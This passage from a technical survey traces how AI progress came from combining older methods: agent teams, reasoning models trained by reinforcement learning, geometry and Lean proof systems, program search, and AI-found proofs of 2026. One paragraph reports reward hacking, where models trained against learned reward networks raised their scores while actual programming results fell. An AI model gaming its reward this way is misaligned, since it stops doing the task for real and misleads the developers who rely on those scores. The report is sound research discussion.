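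Kim and colleagues also found that, with total computation held fixed, extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. A developer willing to pay for more computation can still gain from a team. R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% on BrowseComp with one agent and 93.3% with several, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about four points in the same way. Those teams probably used more computation in total than the single agents did.

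*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams of agents building web applications, each agent used fewer tokens on average as the team grew to about eight agents, then more as coordination took up more of the work. Total token use rose throughout.

Kim and colleagues tested how well they could predict their own experiments, which may be the most useful part of their study for anyone trying to foresee which combinations will work. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it was much easier to tell which design suited a task than how well that design would perform.

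### Early descriptions of agents

The people who built bug-fixing agents had anticipated them. When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, they named "decision-making agents" that act in code as one approach to try, but did not forecast how well such an agent would score. Six of them then helped build SWE-agent, including Shunyu Yao, who had also led the work on ReAct.

Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was outside that group, made a more remarkable forecast. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, is a story about the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, and GPT-3 was the most advanced public language model. He expected programmers to join prompts into "bureaucracies", in which calls to a model handle different parts of a job. His example was an assistant that could take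 the instruction "Buy me a USB stick", compare prices and reviews, and buy one.

In the story *What 2026 looks like*, these systems attract attention in 2022 but are not very useful. In 2023 the excitement becomes "insane" and investors pour in money, but most of the applications do not work. In 2024 some begin to work, though models that write notes to themselves still get "distracted" and drift into nonsense. In 2025 developers put a large model inside a bigger system, train the whole system by reinforcement learning and let it run for longer before it answers. By 2026 assistants do serious economic work.

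The prediction was very close to what happened. AutoGPT appeared in the predicted year of excitement and failed largely as predicted. Developers did then turn to reinforcement learning and longer running times. The predicted date for useful assistants was, if anything, slightly late, since OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was already 74.9% about six months before February 2026.

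The details were less accurate. In the story, the breakthrough comes from Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, which AI systems learn to play as well as human experts in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which otherwise praises the forecast highly, notes that this happened in 2022. Kokotajlo later added that it also happened in a less general way than he had expected. Useful agents grew largely out of work on programming and web research, whereas in the story developers train models on more and more games.

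Kokotajlo wrote that he had to invent much of the detail and expected reality to diverge quickly. The story contains no benchmark scores, so readers cannot check how large a jump he expected. People remember it partly because it proved fairly accurate, and a fair test of foresight would also include forgotten forecasts from 2021. Still, he published a description of the combination before ReAct and correctly predicted that the first versions would disappoint.

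## Reasoning models: step-by-step writing trained by reinforcement learning

Agents became more reliable partly because developers began training the models inside them to reason at length. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Reasoning models combine two techniques that were already years old. They write out their working before they answer, and they learn to do this well through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

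### The components

In July 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, hobbyists noticed that it solved problems better when it wrote out the steps. *NN Inner Monologue*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, recounts that GPT-3 failed at most multiplication problems when users asked only for the answer, but could often solve them when a user set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. This probably helped because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing down intermediate results lets it spread a calculation over many tokens and read the earlier parts back.

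Researchers at Google published the technique in early 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model imitated the style of those examples. This raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57% on a set of school word problems. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes chain-of-thought prompting as a combination of prompting with examples (2020) and research on written explanations (2017).

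The word problems came from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 2021 paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. The team also trained a network, called a verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. Their system wrote many solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

*STaR* (March 2022) introduced a way for a model to learn from its own working. The model solved problems step by step, and the researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. When it failed, they gave it the answer, asked for working that led there, and trained it on that too. They then repeated the cycle with the improved model.

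STaR trained models only on step-by-step reasoning that ended in the right answer. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning also learns from failures. It dates from 1992, and DeepMind had used it to train AlphaGo's policy network. So all the main ideas behind reasoning models had been published by March 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, lists chain-of-thought prompting, verifiers and STaR among the precursors of these models.

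### One training step

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its own reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simpler of the two, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which means that its developers had trained it only to predict text. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take 32 questions that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programming tasks with tests.
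2. Have the model write 16 solutions to each question, with the working first and the answer in a set place.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a reward for following the format.
4. Compare each solution's reward with the others for the same question. Adjust the model's parameters to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

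DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times. The comparison in step 4 uses a number called the advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is the solution's own reward. Suppose the model writes four solutions, all in the right format, and only the first reaches the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four are right, each correct solution gets only +0.58, and the single wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one.

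The same advantage applies to every token of a solution, including any false starts in a solution that reached the right answer. The program does not identify which steps helped. Over many solutions, habits that lead to right answers more often than average, such as checking a result, become more common.

The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, because if all the model's solutions to a question are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 2% at a success rate of 0.1%.

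DeepSeek had introduced this algorithm, called GRPO, in 2024. The usual alternative, PPO, dates from 2017 and needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution. In a test on a small model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well. GRPO made training easier and less computationally demanding, but it was probably not essential.

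### What the combination achieved

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o and with o1-preview, an early version of o1. The table shows percentages of correct answers. (Its figure for GPT-4o on AIME is slightly lower than the 12% in OpenAI's main text.)

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
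| MATH, a set of competition problems | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, postgraduate-level science | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

Large gains in both mathematics and science are good evidence of a real jump. Performance in programming contests also rose, from the 11th to the 89th percentile of human competitors with o1. But the jump was narrower than these results suggest. People did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's on some writing tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports only modest scores on a test of abstract visual puzzles.

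A reasoning model uses far more computation per answer, so some of the gain could come from that alone. As a rough check, the second row of the table shows that taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o raised its AIME score by only four points. Extra computation helped much more once a model had been trained to use it. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

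R1-Zero shows the effect of the training more clearly, because DeepSeek published scores from before and after. Without any human-written solutions to imitate, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the model took the most common of several answers. The first version of the paper gave 71.0% as the lower of the two final scores, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) and many other accounts repeat that figure.

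As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer solutions, and it more often checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times more frequent. Some of the gain depended on how long a solution could be. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the base model on several thousand cleaned-up solutions. The resulting model was initially weaker at mathematics, scoring 59.0% on AIME, but further training raised R1's score to 79.8%, level with the 79.2% of OpenAI's December version of o1.

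Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a very similar method in the same week of January 2025. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an AIME score of 77.5%. This is a clear case of multiple discovery of the method, but less clearly of the idea, because both companies had known for four months that OpenAI had trained a model to reason by reinforcement learning and that it had worked extremely well.

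### Why the recipe from Go failed

DeepSeek had first tried something closer to AlphaGo. Its researchers divided solutions into short pieces and used Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations, with a value network to judge unfinished solutions. They trained the model and the value network on the answers the search found, then searched again with the improved networks. They could not get this cycle to keep improving the model, and give two reasons:

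- A Go player chooses among about 250 moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, and a solution can run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.
- The value network guides every step of the search, so its errors directly affect the result, and a network that judges small pieces of reasoning is hard to train.

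The second problem, which may be more fundamental, is that the text of a long solution so far is a poor guide to the final answer, because the model may later notice and correct an early mistake. A Go position, by contrast, contains nearly everything needed to judge who is winning. Du and colleagues add that a value network could do harm by penalizing wrong turns that the model later recovers from, when the model needs to learn to make and correct such mistakes.

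DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the working, as scored by a network called a process reward model. Its researchers found it hard to define a step outside narrow kinds of problem, and hard to tell whether a given step was right. Automatic labelling was unreliable, and human labelling was too slow to do on a large scale.

Process reward models also encouraged reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task well. DeepSeek saw the same problem with a network that scored helpfulness: during training, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems fell. CLIP-guided image generators had a similar weakness. A program that compares the model's numerical answer with the known one is much harder to exploit.

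The successful method kept AlphaGo's learning from wins and losses but dropped the separate search and the learned evaluation. The model instead searches within the text it writes, by trying an approach, noticing a problem and starting again. In 2022, someone reasoning by analogy with Go could have predicted that reinforcement learning would greatly improve language models, but built the wrong system by keeping the separate search and learned evaluation.

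DeepSeek published these failures, which is unusual, but its account is brief and gives no scores. It warns that the failures do not show that such methods cannot work. Tree search can still improve answers when a good value network already exists. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93% by having the model generate 1,000 answers to each problem and choosing among them with a learned scoring function, so learned evaluation helps when the solutions are complete. Later work, such as *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), uses trees in training again.

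### Whether the training adds ability

R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems. Reinforcement learning may have taught it new ways to reason, or it may have made the model more often reason successfully in ways it already could.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

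Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved in 256 attempts.

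A model given enough attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base models' working on the hardest problems they had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in one set and for five of six AIME problems. The programming results showed the same pattern, even though guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

Distillation, which means training a model on text written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned to solve problems that the base model could not.

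Later replies accept much of this evidence but dispute how far it applies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that the standard method stays within the base model's limits, because the model never produces a correct solution to reward on the problems that most require new reasoning. It argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum, can take the model beyond those limits.

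*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple sub-tasks it can already solve lets it build longer chains of reasoning than the base model could produce. This is plausible because, as with agents, errors accumulate over many steps. A model that can already do each step of a 20-step problem, but only 50% of the time, will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability per step to 90%, it will succeed 12% of the time.

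Yue and colleagues seem to be right about the standard method on the models they tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero's base model had 671 billion, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result. Even where training only makes rare successes common, it helps users, because someone with 256 different answers to an unsolved problem still needs a way to tell which one is right.

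The distinction is still useful for forecasting. If standard training mostly makes a model succeed more often on problems it can already solve, a developer can roughly estimate what training will achieve by sampling the base model hundreds of times and counting the problems it solves at least once. Yue and colleagues treat this count as an approximate upper limit. The trained models in their comparison of six algorithms were still more than 40 points below it, so the count is a better guide to what is possible than to what the next training run will achieve.

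### Why it took until 2024

About two and a half years passed between STaR and o1, most likely because earlier base models were too weak. STaR found that GPT-2 could not start learning arithmetic because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and started repeating themselves as their solutions got longer.

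DeepSeek's later experiments suggest that size was not the only requirement:

| Model | Main training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | Conventional | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
| R1-Zero (671 billion parameters) | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |

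Qwen2-Math-7B has 7 billion parameters, the same number as one of the models that had failed, yet after reinforcement learning it scored nearly three times as high as the conventional version. A plausible reason is that its developers had trained it specifically on mathematics, so it solved enough problems to learn from.

Another possible cause is that DeepSeek's base model picked up some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models. The same experiment addresses this possibility, because Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before o1, and so cannot have copied o1's published reasoning. It may still have learned from the worked solutions of earlier models, which were also much more common on the web in 2024 than in 2022.

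Computing power for the reinforcement learning seems a weaker explanation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, and estimates that renting them would have cost $202,000. A large company could have afforded that in 2022. The expensive part was the base model, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Limits on text length also mattered. GPT-4's standard 8,000-token window was a quarter of R1-Zero's initial limit for a single solution. Many of R1-Zero's solutions were much shorter than that limit, so a smaller window would have weakened the method without ruling it out.

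Neglect probably played a part too. According to DeepSeek, few studies had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, rather than to make models follow human preferences. Developers usually began by training a model to imitate human solutions, which often leave out the checking and backtracking that R1-Zero learned to do. Researchers were working on the general problem, but with other methods that looked promising, such as voting among answers, process reward models and tree search. Nobody seems to have published a test of the 2024 method on a leading model from 2022, which would be the best way to tell these explanations apart.

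### Who expected it

No one appears to have predicted that step-by-step writing would help before hobbyists discovered it. In the notes *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak points out that Google's paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and takes this as a sign that testing a model before release may not reveal everything it can do. But hobbyists needed only about two months, so most of the delay was in academic researchers noticing the technique or publishing it.

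After step-by-step writing became known, several people suggested parts of what came next. In the comments on *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early post about prompting GPT-3 in steps, one reader proposed a distillation step and another thought GPT-3 might be able to check its own output, since criticism seemed easier than generation. The 2022 STaR paper said its method could become the basis of more sophisticated techniques. Gwern's essay lists voting, critics, repeated training on a model's own working, and unit tests as possible additions, which together are close to the full recipe. The list appears alongside a description of the field "as of 2023", but Gwern revises essays over time, so its exact date is uncertain.

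Kokotajlo's story from August 2021 remains the best forecast that gave a date. It placed this kind of training in 2025, a few months too late, and did not mention problems with checkable answers or how much models would improve at mathematics.

The broader ambition was common inside companies. Introducing its interview with three of o1's developers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Sequoia Capital described combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. But it wrote this after o1 had succeeded, and an ambition is weaker evidence than a forecast. Researchers in a neighbouring field recognised the approach immediately. On the day of o1's release, Jason Rute remarked in the discussion *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024) that it closely resembled what already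 worked for formal mathematical proofs.

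## Mathematics: language models with solvers, proof checkers and evolutionary search

The formal proofs that Rute compared with o1 are written so strictly that a computer can check every step. Since about 2020, researchers have paired language models with programs that do this kind of exact work. The model proposes something, such as an extra point in a diagram, the next step of a proof or a short program. The exact program works out what follows from the proposal, or how good it is, and the result guides the next proposal. The pairing helps because an exact program has endless possible next steps and no good way to choose among them. A language model can suggest promising ones, and although it often makes mistakes, the exact program rarely does.

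### Adding a point to a triangle

In January 2024 DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a very easy problem, which is to prove that if sides AB and AC of triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal too.

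1. A solver applies its rules of geometry to the known facts until nothing new follows. Here it gets stuck.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes an extra point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The solver runs again. It now knows that BD = DC, so triangles ABD and ACD have three matching pairs of sides: AB and AC, BD and DC, and AD, which they share. Their angles at B and C must therefore be equal.
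4. Because D lies on the line BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle, and the proof is complete.

If the solver had got stuck again, the model would have proposed another point. One problem from the 2015 olympiad needed three.

Half of the solver, called a deductive database, dates from 2000 and applies a fixed list of geometric rules. DeepMind added the other half, which writes facts about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and combines them.

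Few geometry proofs are written in a form a computer can read, so Trinh and colleagues made their own training data. They generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the solver deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the theorem, and these became examples of useful extra points. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved extra points.

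They tested AlphaGeometry and several alternatives on 30 olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, an older algebraic technique | 10 |
| Full solver, no extra points | 14 |
| Solver with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Solver with points from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Connecting the solver to GPT-4 let it solve only one more problem, while connecting it to a model trained on the new data let it solve 11 more. AlphaGeometry is therefore a less pure combination than RAG, since much of its success depended on a new way of making training data. Extra computation is a weaker explanation for its success. The version with human-written rules ran 250 parallel processes for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computation, and AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when limited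 to less than 2% of its usual search.

The 30 problems exclude the quarter of olympiad geometry problems that the solver's language could not express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that an improved version of the system solved 84% of all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original.

### Two old methods side by side

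Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, turns geometry into algebra. In the triangle above, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The fact that AB = AC becomes

c(2x − c) = 0,

and the claim that the two angles are equal becomes

y(c − 2x) = 0.

B and C are different points, so c is not zero. The first equation then gives c = 2x, which makes the second true. Wu's method carries out this kind of elimination mechanically for many equations at once. It needs no extra points, but the equations can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and its output is tedious to read.

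Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retested Wu's method three months after AlphaGeometry appeared. It solved 15 of the 30 problems instead of the 10 Trinh and colleagues had reported, although the software could not express four of the others. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's solver, stopping when either succeeded, and solved 21 problems without any neural network. Wu's method alongside the whole of AlphaGeometry solved 27, while the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

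This is a very simple combination, because the two methods exchange no information. The total is the number of problems that at least one of them can solve. The solver can do 14 and Wu's method 15, but eight of these are the same problems, so the total is 21.

This result had been only partly available for decades, because the solver's algebraic half was new in 2024. Someone could have run Wu's method alongside the deductive database at any time since 2000, but the database alone solves only seven of the problems, so the total would have been between 15 and 22. The algebraic half relies on standard linear algebra, however, and everything ran on a laptop in under five minutes per problem, so a research group could probably have built the whole system ten years earlier. Researchers may have had little reason to try, since the 30-problem test did not exist until 2024 and many people had dismissed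 algebraic methods as slow and unreadable.

A later result raises doubts about how much AlphaGeometry needed its neural network. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, wrote a solver about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and gave it extra points chosen at random. It solved 25 of the 30 problems, the same number as AlphaGeometry. When they favoured points with special properties, such as those where three lines meet, it solved 28. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's proofs was wrong because it assumed without proof that three points lay on a line.

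Duan and colleagues used fewer attempts than AlphaGeometry had, so the number of attempts does not explain why random points did better. The better solver is a likelier cause. It can finish processing a crowded diagram before time runs out, and it can handle two definitions of the same point, which AlphaGeometry's could not. Duan and colleagues did not try AlphaGeometry's language model with the new solver, so it is unknown how much the model would add there. But the ablation by Trinh and colleagues measured what the model added to one particular solver, and a better solver could apparently make up for the model's absence.

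Others were working on the same idea. Duan and colleagues mention TongGeometry, a 2024 system that combined neural networks with tree search and solved all 30 problems.

### Lean and AlphaProof

Most of mathematics has no equivalent of the geometry solver, but it does have proof checkers. One of them, Lean, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created it in the 2010s, and for several years only one other person added code to it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that Lean became much better known in 2021, after the mathematician Peter Scholze asked its users to check a complicated new proof.

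Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean shows the known facts, a = 2m and b = 2n, and the goal, to find a whole number k with a + b = 2k. The model proposes k = m + n. Lean replaces the goal with 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and a built-in algebra routine finishes the proof. If the model had proposed k = m × n, the routine would have failed, and the model would have had to try something else. Choosing k is the same kind of step as choosing the midpoint D.

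In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-f proposed proof steps to a checker. DeepMind's AlphaProof added training in the style of AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof checker Lean lets a system learn by trial and error, much as the rules of Go did. A network proposes steps, a search explores them, and a complete proof counts as a win. DeepMind also used a language model to translate large numbers of problems from ordinary language into Lean for practice.

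AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad. The Lean project's timeline lists this as a silver-medal performance, and it was one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

DeepSeek could not get a similar method to work on ordinary written reasoning. A plausible reason for the difference is that Lean shows everything that remains to be proved after each step, so a network can evaluate an unfinished proof much as it would a Go position. Lean also rejects an invalid step immediately, whereas a mistake in ordinary prose may go unnoticed for pages.

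### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and simpler searches

In some problems, the goal is to find the best example of something, not a proof. One is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Good arrangements are hard to find but easy to check. The radii in a grid of 25 equal circles add up to 2.5, and the best known arrangements of 26 reach about 2.636.

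*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs that produce mathematical examples. An exact evaluator runs each program and scores the output. FunSearch also borrows from evolutionary search, a much older technique. It keeps several separate populations of programs, favours high-scoring programs, and shows the model a few at a time to recombine into new ones. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the same approach on a larger scale.

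In 2026 two groups tested whether the evolutionary part was necessary. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, took nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and spent $20 on each with every method. One simple method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. Another showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, a public system similar to AlphaEvolve. Four of the nine problems show the range of results:

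| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Shown earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

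Independently generated programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method that showed the model earlier programs did so on six. AlphaEvolve was far ahead on the spheres, but DeepMind probably spent much more than $20 and gave it more expert advice, so its lead is weak evidence for evolutionary search.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the best program so far and repeatedly asked a model to improve it. Using fairly small public models and eight graphics processors, they beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing and minimum overlap by less than 0.01% each, but did not match it on sums and differences of sets. On circle packing, building on the best program worked better than making independent attempts. Keeping separate populations and deliberately mixing programs did not improve results further.

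On these problems, nearly all the gain seems to come from combining a language model with an exact evaluator. Evolutionary search is the distinctive part of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve's design, but it may have contributed little to their results.

How people set up a problem can matter more than either. On one of the nine problems, a bound called the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the other methods had lowered the best value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to search a wider class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482.

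### Gold medals without a proof checker

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit, without Lean or a geometry solver. Human graders marked the proofs.

By 2025, solving olympiad problems no longer required combining a language model with a solver or proof checker, although that had been the best method only a year before. There had been a small sign of this in geometry, where AlphaGeometry2's language models could write whole proofs in addition to suggesting points, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers had also taught reasoning models to catch many of their own mistakes, and catching mistakes had been one of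 the main reasons to attach a checker.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured roughly how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI reasoning model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known mathematical tools in an area where nobody seems to have applied them before. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

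### The proofs of late 2026

Nine experts can check one proof, but by October there were hundreds of proofs to check. On 6 October OpenAI published results from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems covered by the results. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription product.

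In several cases Lean seems to have come in only after the model had found the argument, so its main contribution was to make the results easier to trust. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that its system generated the arguments and that staff helped put them into Lean. Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

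Trust mattered most for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof found with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. A prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

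Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
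- Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical guarantee that they cannot accept a false one.

AlphaGeometry's faulty proof shows why the last check is worthwhile, since an error in an exact program can let a false step through.

On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours. A specialist had already spent months reading it.

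A Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement it proves. Torres also describes a paper showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, follows a different argument from the written proof. Checking the Lean proof therefore does not validate the written one. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, while the written papers also give an argument that there are infinitely many (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

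Acceptance by Lean also doesn't make a proof understandable. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic staff and Claude published a version with about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on 13 statements that it does not prove.

Since Alpöge did not fully understand the argument, an error in one of its roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas could easily have gone unnoticed without a checker. It is less clear how far Lean also guided the search. Claude probably used failed checks to find which parts to redo, but Lean could not supply the central idea. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof adapts Stepanov's method, which had settled a simpler version of the problem, by imitating one of its key steps with a long chain of operations called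 theta lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with that idea. Both Stepanov's method and theta lifts were already known, so the proof itself rests partly on a new combination.

By then, researchers had been pairing language models with proof checkers for about six years. Lean and Mathlib had grown in the meantime, but better models probably account for most of the progress. Human guidance mattered too, at least for the Riemann hypothesis. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but thought both contributed.

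## Finding software vulnerabilities: a dangerous capability built from known parts

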